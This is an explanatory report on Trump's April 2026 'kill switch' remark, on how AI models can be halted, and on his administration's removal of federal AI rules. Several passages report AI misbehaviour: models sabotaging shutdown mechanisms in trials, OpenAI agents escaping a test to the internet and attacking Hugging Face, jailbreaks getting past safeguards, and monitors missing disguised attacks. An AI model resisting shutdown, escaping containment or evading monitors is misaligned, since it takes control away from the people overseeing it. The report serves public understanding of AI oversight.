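# Trump's April 2026 kill-switch remark and his administration's AI policy

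## Background: how AI models are run, how they are stopped, and who can order it

An AI kill switch is any means of stopping an AI system, from closing one customer's account to cutting the power to the computers that run it. The term has no settled legal meaning in the United States. In a Fox Business interview broadcast on 15 April 2026, President Donald Trump was asked whether government should have safeguards on AI, a "kill switch", and he answered "There should be", as Reuters reported in *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (2026). His administration had spent the previous fifteen months removing federal rules on AI and opposing state ones. How far its later actions match the remark depends on what anyone can physically stop and who has the legal power to order it, which the term "kill switch" does not distinguish.

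### How a frontier model is served

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections between simple processing nodes arranged in layers. Training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The first stage alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. After training, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

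Running a trained model is called inference. When a person asks for a holiday itinerary, the company's computers pass the request through the weights and send back the result. Most users never have access to the weights. They use an app or a website, or a product whose maker has connected it to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. A shop's customer-service chatbot may therefore depend on a model that the shop neither owns nor controls. The weights of a model served over an API stay on the developer's servers, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

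Companies also put software around the model, including filters that check requests and answers for dangerous content. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model so that it does what these safeguards are meant to block. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could get past the safeguards about half the time.

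An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. Its developer connects a model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a command line, and a program carries out the model's requests. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law handles the halting of machines, explains that a model told to send an email produces only a request, and a program with access to the email account sends the message. That program often runs on a different firm's server from the model, so there is more than one place to halt an agent and more than one owner who could be asked to do it.

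### What each kind of stop reaches

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published about two and a half years before Trump's remark, lists what a developer can do when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous, from the mildest response to the most severe. The mildest is to block an account, an internet address or a whole group of users while the model keeps running for everyone else. Paying customers are fairly easy to identify, but people who reach the model through another company's product are much harder to tell apart. A developer can also restrict access to an approved list of users, such as emergency services. Capping the number of prompts per hour slows misuse without shutting anyone out.

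Disabling a capability affects every user at once but leaves them connected. The company might filter out answers that look like malware or viral genomes, or take away an agent's browser. This rarely removes anything from the weights. O'Brien and colleagues note that the usual training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers without deleting its ability to give them, which is why a jailbreak can still elicit them. An agent that loses one tool may also retry, substitute another or find a different way to complete the task.

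The next option is to cut off all access to a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in June 2026, when it closed its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to every customer after a government order about foreign nationals (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Cutting access is quick and reversible, but it breaks every product built on the model at once, which in some industries could cause deaths or serious economic loss. Earlier withdrawals were less disruptive because little depended on the models yet. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days.

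Cutting off customers does not stop a company from running the model for its own purposes, but stopping inference does. In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, about 1,200 agents found a way out to the open internet, and 700 of them attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Closing customer accounts would not have stopped them. Perez observes that even after inference stops, instructions the model has already issued may still be carried out, because the program that executes them is running somewhere else.

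The most drastic step is to shut down hardware by disconnecting the part of the data centre where the model runs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats this as relatively straightforward so long as the AI is confined to data centres; finding which machines a runaway system is on is harder. For a shutdown to work, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people must spot the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. A power cut can also corrupt the logs that investigators would need, and it doesn't reverse anything the system has already done, such as sending messages or making payments.

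All of these steps act on computers that the developer owns, rents or can have switched off, and none affects weights that other people have already downloaded. Some developers publish their weights (such models are called open-weight), and anyone who has a copy can run the model on their own machines, with no account to suspend, and can retrain it to weaken its safeguards. Taking down the download page prevents new downloads but doesn't remove existing copies. O'Brien and colleagues left open-source models out of their scheme for this reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" there. Stolen weights pose the same problem. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so even a fully successful stop on a closed model may keep its abilities out of general circulation for months, but probably not permanently.

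A separate worry is that a model might work against its own shutdown. Perez recounts experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs. Those trials used staged dilemmas, and the figure was about 16% in a benchmark of ordinary, benign situations. Either rate is a reason not to rely on telling the model to stop. But the program around the model is conventional software, and revoking its passwords or cutting its connection works whatever the model produces.

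### Who can order a stop

A company can take any of these steps with its own model whenever it chooses, subject to its contracts. In practice, stops of any kind are uncommon. Perez used two language models to classify some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. In cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had the practical means to intervene, but nobody had clear authority. In cases involving vehicles and robots, the technical means were mostly absent. The means plainly exist for a frontier model on a company's own servers, so the main difficulty there is authority.

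A president's most visible tool is the executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies. An order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated, according to *Executive Orders*, a guide for Congress (Richards, 2021). In the leading case, from 1952, President Truman faced a strike during the Korean War and ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. Courts still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act goes against what Congress wants.

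So a president can tell agencies what to buy, what to test and which existing powers to use. An order for a private company to switch off a model, with no statute behind it, would fall at best into Jackson's uncertain middle category. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a president also generally cannot preempt, or override, state laws without an act of Congress. The next president can revoke any of these orders.

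Congress has delegated some powers that come close to a power to order an AI model shut down. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Trump used it in 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants open, and President Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, Congress wrote the act with steel mills and tank factories in mind, and it fits a dispute over AI safeguards awkwardly. The extension in force in early 2026 ran to September of that year. The act is meant to get things made, so using it to turn off a service would seem to stretch its purpose.

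Agencies can act on their own under existing statutes. The most important so far has been the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department restricts the sale of sensitive technology abroad. The department's rules also count the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. To move fast, the department can send an "is-informed" letter to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular item or activity. The letter takes effect without the usual public consultation. HSF Kramer, a law firm, notes in *License to model* (2026) that the chipmaker Nvidia had received such letters over sales to China as recently as 2025.

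Export controls can be applied quickly, but they are poorly suited to stopping an AI model. Export law covers things that cross a border or pass to a foreigner. When a user in Paris puts a question to an American model, the answer crosses the border but the weights stay where they were. Rozenshtein doubts that this counts as an export, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog reaches a similar view from the text of the statute and the regulations. The House apparently had doubts too, since it passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. A more basic limit is that a power over exports gives the government no obvious way to stop Americans from using an American model at home.

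That would almost certainly take a new law. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) reviewed statutes that might be used, including export controls and the Defense Production Act, and concluded that a robust system of oversight would be hard to build without new legislation. Only Congress can create a standing power to halt a running system, back it with fines and give companies a route to the courts, and by October 2026 it had not done so. Perez compared forty AI laws, standards and company policies from several countries and found binding requirements about stopping in seven, but no American law specific to AI that lets an authority halt a system in operation. California and New York require developers to report serious incidents, but that duty does not give an authority the power to halt a system.

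Governments can also ask developers to act voluntarily. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, works through voluntary agreements with developers. A company that wants federal contracts or fears an is-informed letter may find a request hard to refuse, but refusing is legal.

### Five questions about any stopping power

Because these instruments differ so much, it helps to ask the same five questions about each order, bill and agreement. The first is who may stop what. A power to suspend foreign users is much narrower than a power to halt inference, though a company that cannot tell which users are foreign may end up doing nearly the same thing under either. Then there is the trigger, meaning the event or evidence that permits a stop, and who judges whether it has been met. Perez found that laws often leave this judgement to the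 regulated company, which has a strong incentive to be lenient.

The third question is whether the instrument is binding, meaning what happens to a company that ignores it. The fourth is whether and how a company can appeal. The speed of an appeal matters as much as its fairness, because a company loses customers every day its model is offline and a hearing months later is worth little to it. But if an appeal suspends the order, a possibly dangerous system keeps running until the appeal is decided.

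The fifth question is whether any document cites Trump's remark. The Future of Life Institute quoted the interview the day after the broadcast, in *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026), but it is a campaign group and not part of the government. The evidence that would tie an official action to the remark is a text or an official's statement that mentions it. Timing alone is weak evidence, because other events in 2026 could have prompted the action. When two congressmen introduced a kill-switch bill that July, the news site Semafor connected it to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed the same week.

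### Timeline

- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an executive order directed against state AI laws.
- 15 April 2026: Fox Business broadcasts the interview in which Trump says "There should be".
- 5 June 2026: The Federal Register publishes Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary early government access to new frontier models.
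- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic withdraws both from everyone, and Fable 5 returns worldwide on 1 July.
- 23 July 2026: Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduce the AI Kill Switch Act.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and executives of six technology companies sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
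- Early October 2026: Congress has still enacted no law that sets up a federal power to stop AI systems, as Perez records.

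## What Trump said on Fox Business in April 2026

Trump's remark about a kill switch takes up one line of a long interview that was mostly about the war with Iran. Maria Bartiromo, host of *Mornings with Maria* on Fox Business, recorded the interview on Tuesday 14 April, and the network broadcast it the next day. She also asked about petrol prices, the Federal Reserve, the midterm elections and the moon. Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks with Maria Bartiromo on Her Fox Business Show* (2026) is a full transcript, prepared by the service CQ Factbase.

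AI first came up as a contest with China. Trump said the United States was leading because he had let AI companies build their own power plants instead of drawing on the public grid. He did not mention any risk.

Bartiromo later returned to AI. According to news reports, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had called an emergency meeting with the major banks about a model made by Anthropic. She said the worry was that criminals could use it to hack into banks faster than the banks could respond, and she asked Trump whether he saw a systemic threat, meaning one to the financial system as a whole. "Not systemic, we'll work it out," Trump answered. He said AI had some bad aspects but mostly good ones, such as new cures for diseases. He added that "we have to be careful with it", as with everything else. The mention of Powell then led him to talk about the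 cost of renovating the Federal Reserve's building, and they didn't return to AI for a while.

### Why Mythos alarmed the banks

The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. The company held back from a broad release because it feared that Mythos could expose previously unknown software flaws, according to RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. Security specialists call such flaws zero-days because the software's maker has had no time to fix them, so attackers can use them before a repair exists. In tests before the announcement, Mythos found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, including flaws that decades of human review had missed. Banks had particular reason to worry because, as Reuters noted, they still rely on old technology, which is often hard to repair quickly.

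Bessent and Powell met the bank chiefs at the Treasury on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the discussions, reports that the meeting was meant to ensure that banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. According to the news site OODA Loop, the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended, but Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not. Most of them were already in Washington for an industry group's board meeting.

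Kevin Hassett, the White House's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on the record but made it sound less dramatic than "emergency" suggests. In Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), he says that the bankers were already in town and that Bessent brought them over to go through the cyber risks. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thought the meeting "undoubtedly" grew out of Anthropic's talks with the government about what Mythos could do for attackers and defenders. This is the firm's inference, but the timing makes it reasonable. In all these accounts, the officials wanted banks to strengthen their defences, which is a different remedy from switching a model off.

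Some of the best public evidence of how dangerous Mythos was came from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

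These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attack requires many steps in sequence across several machines. So the institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to fully controlling it, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that a newer version of Mythos finished in six of ten attempts.

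The simulation was easier than a real attack. The testers told Mythos to attack and gave it access to the network, so it did not have to break in from outside. Nobody was defending the network, the usual defensive software was missing, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos could take over small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A large bank presumably belongs in the second group, despite its old software. Trump's answer, "not systemic", was therefore defensible in mid-April, though he gave it with more confidence than the test results could support.

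### The two questions and the answer

After the digression about the Federal Reserve, Bartiromo said she wanted to "close the loop on AI" and asked whether, in a worst case, the technology could undermine confidence in the banking system. "Yeah, probably," Trump said, adding that it could also make banking better and more secure.

She then asked two questions without pausing for an answer between them: whether government should have "some safeguards", and "Should there be a kill switch for some of these AI agents?" Trump replied, "There should be but let me say we're leading in AI." He said that America was well ahead of China, that companies were building plants nobody had imagined before, and that AI would be bigger than the internet. He added that there were always difficulties at this stage of a technology, and that AI could make banking safer and more efficient. Bartiromo moved on to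 the midterm elections without a follow-up question.

Trump's wording suggests that he was answering the question about the kill switch. "There should be" repeats the words of "Should there be", while the natural reply to a question about what government should have is "it should" or "yes". But he was speaking unscripted, and a person who hears two questions at once may well answer both, or only their general point. "There should be" could also be short for "there should be safeguards". If he meant only that, he committed himself to very little, since the advice that Bessent and Powell gave the banks could count as a safeguard.

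Even if he did mean the kill switch, Bartiromo had asked only about "some" AI agents, not about AI in general or the models that agents run on. She mentioned government only when she asked about safeguards, and she did not say whether an official, the developer or the business using the agent would hold the kill switch. A person could agree with her and still want no new law, because companies can already stop their own agents and some buy software to do it. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes one such product, Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and it blocks the passwords and other credentials that the agent needs to continue.

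A switch of that kind would not have helped with the danger Bartiromo had just described, that criminals could direct an AI system against a bank. The bank can shut down its own agents but not the attackers'. Only whoever serves the attackers' model, or owns the machines it runs on, could shut those down, and if the attackers have their own copy of the weights, they may own the machines too. Neither Bartiromo nor Trump discussed this in the few seconds they spent on the subject, so we can't tell from the exchange which kind of stop he had in mind, or whether he had one in mind at all.

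### Whether Trump called for a kill switch

Bartiromo introduced the phrase "kill switch", and Trump did not repeat it. He named no agency, law or technical method, gave no example of when anyone should use such a switch, and did not ask anyone to build one, so saying that he "called for" a kill switch overstates what happened. As in his previous answer, he made a brief concession, said "but", and then turned to the benefits of AI. In his next answer, about the midterms, he listed "the biggest regulation cuts ever" among his achievements.

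There is a case for giving the remark more weight, because Trump did not agree with everything Bartiromo put to him. He had rejected the word "systemic" outright and could have dismissed the kill switch too, perhaps as something that would help China. He had also voiced unease about AI in February 2024, when he was out of office. He told Bartiromo then that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", as The Washington Times (2024) reported, and that there was "no real solution" to it.

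But that earlier interview also shows how little his remarks predict policy. His example in 2024 was a fake that showed him making a speech about somebody's product, a very different danger from a machine that needs to be switched off. Less than a year later he returned to office and began removing federal rules on AI, apparently unconcerned about the danger he had described.

Trump agreed, when asked, that there should be a kill switch for some AI agents. Officials and members of Congress who want controls can quote his answer, but it does not require any agency to act.

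### How others reported and used the answer

News reports broadened the remark. The Reuters headline referred cautiously to safeguards in the banking system, but the article merged Bartiromo's two questions into one, in which she asks whether government should have safeguards, "a 'kill switch'", and he says there should be. The merged question gives the government control of the switch, which her words did not do, and omits the limit to some agents. Reuters also ended the quotation before the "but". The next day, Business Today's *AI makes banking “better, safer and more secure": US President Donald Trump* (2026), an Indian article that drew on Reuters, reported that Trump supported the idea that governments should be able to control AI or shut it down.

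American public radio took the remark as a sign of a policy change. On 14 May, WVXU (2026) carried a report that contrasted Trump's answers on Fox with his earlier hostility to AI rules and said the White House was now sending "a different message". Eight days later, a report on WLRN (2026) went further and quoted him indirectly as saying there should be regulations around AI. The transcript contains no such statement, and the only regulations he mentioned in the interview were the ones he had cut.

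The broader claim that the administration's attitude was shifting has better support than this one answer. Officials had started to use the word "safety", Bessent had warned the banks in person, and in June the White House issued an order on early government access to new models. The bank meeting is stronger evidence than the interview because two senior officials took action, and they did so a week before Bartiromo asked her question. Mythos probably prompted both the meeting and Trump's answer.

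The Future of Life Institute made the most ambitious use of the remark. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, called Trump "exactly right" and said that advanced AI needs a robust off-switch so that humans never lose control of it. But Aguirre was writing about AI that escapes human control, while Bartiromo had asked about people using AI to attack banks. The institute also believes that nobody should build highly superhuman AI, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's pride in the plants being built to run it. Its statement cited the British test but omitted that Mythos had finished the simulated attack in only three of ten attempts, on a network without defenders.

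Aguirre proposed building the off-switch into AI chips. He argued that software safeguards will not be enough for much more capable systems, so the hardware needs controls too. The security features that let an owner remotely disable a stolen iPhone also exist on AI chips, he said, and could confine a model or stop it running. His institute had built a prototype, and he concluded that a company like Nvidia could do the same at scale.

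Others had proposed something similar. Scribner describes a 2024 design from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid "operating license". If the license lapses, the chip stops, and so does any model running on it. This could stop even copies of a model that its developer no longer controls, as long as they run on licensed chips.

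The think tank was more cautious than Aguirre about what a kill switch would require. Existing versions of the technology would need hardening against skilled people trying to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to cooperate to put the mechanism in every cutting-edge chip. Chips already in use without it would presumably keep working, perhaps for years.

A switch is also useful only if someone notices that it is needed. Scribner reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring against 40 simulated attacks designed to be hard to spot. The monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. Aguirre's claim that hardware control is "entirely feasible" is plausible for a new chip whose maker and owner both want the feature, but his prototype is a small part of what it would take to build a switch that could reliably stop any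 dangerous AI.

### What Trump said about AI from April to July

Six days after the Fox broadcast, Trump called in to CNBC's *Squawk Box* (transcript in CNBC, 2026). Co-host Andrew Ross Sorkin asked about Anthropic, which the administration had declared a "supply chain risk", a label that marks a supplier as a security danger. Parts of the government were reportedly still using its Claude model. Trump complained that the company had "started telling our military how to operate", but he said its people had come to the White House for good talks and were "shaping up". He thought a deal for the Defense Department to use its models was possible. Nobody asked him about safeguards or a kill switch, and he didn't raise them, although Anthropic had made the model that prompted Bartiromo's questions.

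Trump's next notable comments on Anthropic followed the government's June order about foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When Axios asked whether he still considered the company or its chief executive, Dario Amodei, a national security threat, he replied "not now, but a week ago, maybe", according to Burg (2026), in *Trump Says He No Longer Views Anthropic as National Security Threat*. He said the company had behaved "very responsibly to our request". Again he was judging a company's conduct, and did not present the episode as a test of how government should stop a dangerous system.

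Trump came closest to the April remark on 2 July, in an interview with Joe Kernen of CNBC. Kernen asked whether Chinese AI was catching up and whether new restrictions on technology would make sense. Trump answered that "you need some guard rails" but should do "as little as possible" (Senate Democrats, *Joe Kernen Interviews President Trump for CNBC in the Oval Office*, 2026). He added that when the administration thinks there is a "bad player", "we stop the player quickly and effectively", and said it had recently done so.

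Trump did not name the case. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since Fable 5 had returned to customers only the day before, but Kernen's question was about China and he may have meant something else. Either way, he was talking about the government stopping somebody, which is more than he had said in April. But he described a power he believed he already had and had used, and did not ask for a new one. The words "kill switch" do not appear in the interview.

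That position left little room for legislation. In early August he said that Congress wanted to regulate the AI industry "out of business" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Trump Says Congress Wants to Regulate AI Industry ‘Out of Business’*). In April he had agreed that there should be a way to stop some AI agents. By September he was saying that we "always have something to stop them", as Scribner quotes him.

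## The removal of federal AI rules in 2025

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, no federal rule let an official shut down a company's AI model, so he had no kill switch to abolish. The main requirement he removed was that developers tell the government what they were building. In May his administration also dropped a set of export limits, two days before companies were due to start complying. The statutes that authorized both stayed in force.

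### What Biden's order required

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Secretary to make developers of the most powerful AI models report to the government "on an ongoing basis" (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to report any training they were doing or planning, how they protected that work from attackers, who owned and held the models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

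Until Commerce officials wrote a more detailed definition, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report its location and computing power. Even a cluster of that size would need about eleven and a half days at its theoretical maximum speed to reach 10²⁶ operations, and longer in practice, so only a very large project would come near the general threshold.

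AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a copy of Biden's order in a database of AI laws and policies, defines "dual-use foundation models" as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are very good at dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to be. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Models counted even if their developers had added safeguards. The order only required companies to file reports on models that could evade human control, a danger close to the fear behind many calls for a kill switch.

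The order's reporting section set no reporting deadline tied to a model's release. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had written guidance on testing, companies had to report only the relevant tests they had already chosen to run. The section also gave the Commerce Secretary no power to delay a launch, halt training or withdraw a model, so a company could report alarming results and release the model the next day. Some later accounts make the order sound stricter than it was. For example, PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reports that developers had to conduct safety tests and share the results with the government before releasing a model.

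Biden relied "principally" on the Defense Production Act for legal authority, according to the law firm Covington (2023). The order tied the reports to the act by describing them as a way to ensure the "continuous availability" of safe and reliable AI.

Biden used a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to cover foreign customers of American cloud companies. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring those companies to report any foreigner who trained a large model that could help with hacking. In his notice to Congress, he described this as a response to a continuing national emergency over cyberattacks.

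The order also began work on stricter rules. Biden asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. He told other officials to take steps towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Trump's officials later complained that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". That was a fair prediction, although the duty already in force was light.

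### The two orders of January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, ending the presidential instruction to collect reports from developers. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th of 78 revoked orders and memoranda. The introduction criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but does not mention AI.

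Revoking Biden's order left in place the Defense Production Act, which only Congress can repeal, and the national cyber emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015. In March 2025 Trump wrote to the Speaker of the House that Biden's order was gone but that the emergency "remains in effect". As long as the act and the emergency remained in force, Trump or a later president could bring back much the same reporting duties by signing another order.

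Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy. Until a repeal could be completed, agencies were to grant every exemption the law allowed. These steps were necessary because revoking an executive order does not automatically repeal the rules agencies have already issued under it.

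Trump also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI, and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Revising the memoranda did not relieve private developers of any duty, because the memoranda governed agencies. The important change for developers had already happened on 20 January.

The administration argued in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), that Biden's order had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and threatened American leadership in the technology. It also complained that Biden's policies reflected ideological bias, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank. The fact sheet does not name any company that the reporting requirement had held back or estimate the cost of complying.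 The paperwork was probably a minor expense for any firm that could afford to train a model above the threshold, so the better argument for repeal was that more rules might have followed.

### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy to other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", and that the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety". Roll Call published the full speech as *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). The speech had no legal effect. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the United States did not sign a joint statement that more than 60 nations signed.

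Vance said that when a dominant firm asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the firm. This is a reasonable worry about licensing, which large companies can usually afford and small ones often can't. It is a weaker objection to the duty that Trump had just revoked, because the threshold of 10²⁶ operations affected the biggest developers and spared "the startups and the grad students" whom Vance wanted to protect. Small biology labs had more cause to complain, since their threshold was much lower.

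Supporters liked the speech's broader principle. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praises the speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to build and sell new technology without asking the government first. That principle conflicts with requiring officials to approve models before release, but less with a kill switch, which would be used only after a system had turned out to be dangerous. Someone could therefore share Vance's view of regulation and still give Trump's April 2026 answer.

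Near the end, Vance said that not all safety concerns "go out the window". He described the dangers from foreign governments in the most detail. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, and to block authoritarian regimes that use AI for spying and propaganda. He did not discuss what to do if an American company's own model became dangerous.

### The export rule that never took effect

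Five days before leaving office, the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set new limits on exports of advanced AI technology. It covered chips and the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025.

On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told his staff not to enforce the rule, and the bureau said it would publish the formal repeal and a replacement later.

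So companies never had to comply with the rule. Like export controls generally, it would not have stopped a developer from serving its American customers, even if it had been in force.

The Commerce Department also kept, and in places tightened, its other controls. On the same day, it warned companies about the legal risks of using certain chips made by China's Huawei, and about letting Chinese developers train or run models on American chips. The law firm Reed Smith (2025) noted that the department was emphasising its "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence for an otherwise unrestricted item because of its intended use or user. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) concluded that companies now had more checking to do.

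The Export Control Reform Act also stayed in force, so the department could still send a company an is-informed letter. The government probably used that power against Anthropic in June 2026, according to *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), an article on the national security law site Just Security. The 2025 decision therefore removed a published rule but left the department able to restrict individual companies in private.

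### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration had set up the institute within NIST to test advanced models. Dropping "safety" from the name fitted the tone of Vance's speech, but the change removed no legal duty from developers, because taking part in the institute's tests had been voluntary.

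The work continued under the new name. Seven weeks later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which gave CAISI many jobs, including helping federal agencies evaluate AI systems, setting technical standards for high-security data centres, and working with leading developers to protect their models from hackers and disloyal employees. The centre was also to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. None of these jobs gave it authority over an American developer that declined to cooperate.

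### The AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, makes recommendations to federal agencies. It did not itself repeal any rule or impose a duty on a private company. The text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

Much of America's AI Action Plan concerns deregulation. The White House argued that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and that agencies should revise or repeal rules that hold it back. Officials would also review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years, along with its past orders and settlements, and try to change any that unduly burdened AI. The plan also recommended limiting some federal funding for states with restrictive AI laws, an early step in the administration's campaign against those laws.

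The plan's support for open-weight models bears more directly on kill switches. The White House called the choice to release an open or closed model "fundamentally up to the developer", but it wanted American open models to become global standards, partly because start-ups and universities can use them without depending on one supplier. These are real advantages, but nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded. If the policy succeeded, there would be more models that neither their developers nor the government could switch off.

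The security side of the plan is more substantial than Vance's speech might suggest. The White House acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier models "are poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a given answer. It proposed a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, with help from CAISI, to study interpretability (how a model arrives at its outputs), resistance to attack and "AI control systems". The plan does not define that last term, but researchers generally use "AI control" for ways of preventing harm even when a model can't be trusted, which would include a reliable way to halt it. The stated reason for the research was that the armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict.

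The plan also called for testing frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. CAISI was to lead this work in partnership with developers. Biden's order had covered the same risks but required developers to file reports, whereas under the plan the government would learn about a model's abilities through cooperation or its own tests. The plan specified no recourse for officials if a company refused to cooperate or a test revealed a danger.

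The plan's passage on incident response aims to limit damage to critical services when AI fails. The White House wanted emergency cyber teams to have standards and equipment for AI incidents, and wanted the government's existing instructions for handling cyberattacks to cover AI systems. Such a team might well disconnect a faulty system with its owner's consent, but the plan does not let the team order an unwilling company to do so.

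Another recommendation was that the Defense Department seek agreements with cloud companies for "priority access to computing resources" during a national emergency. If a military task displaced a commercial model from its machines, that model might slow down or stop. But the purpose was to secure computing for the armed forces, regardless of whether the displaced model posed any danger.

None of these texts, from Biden's order to the Action Plan, gives the government the power to shut down a company's model or requires developers to build a way to do so. Trump was therefore not defending an existing proposal from his administration when he agreed in the Fox interview that there should be a kill switch.

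### The arguments over the repeal

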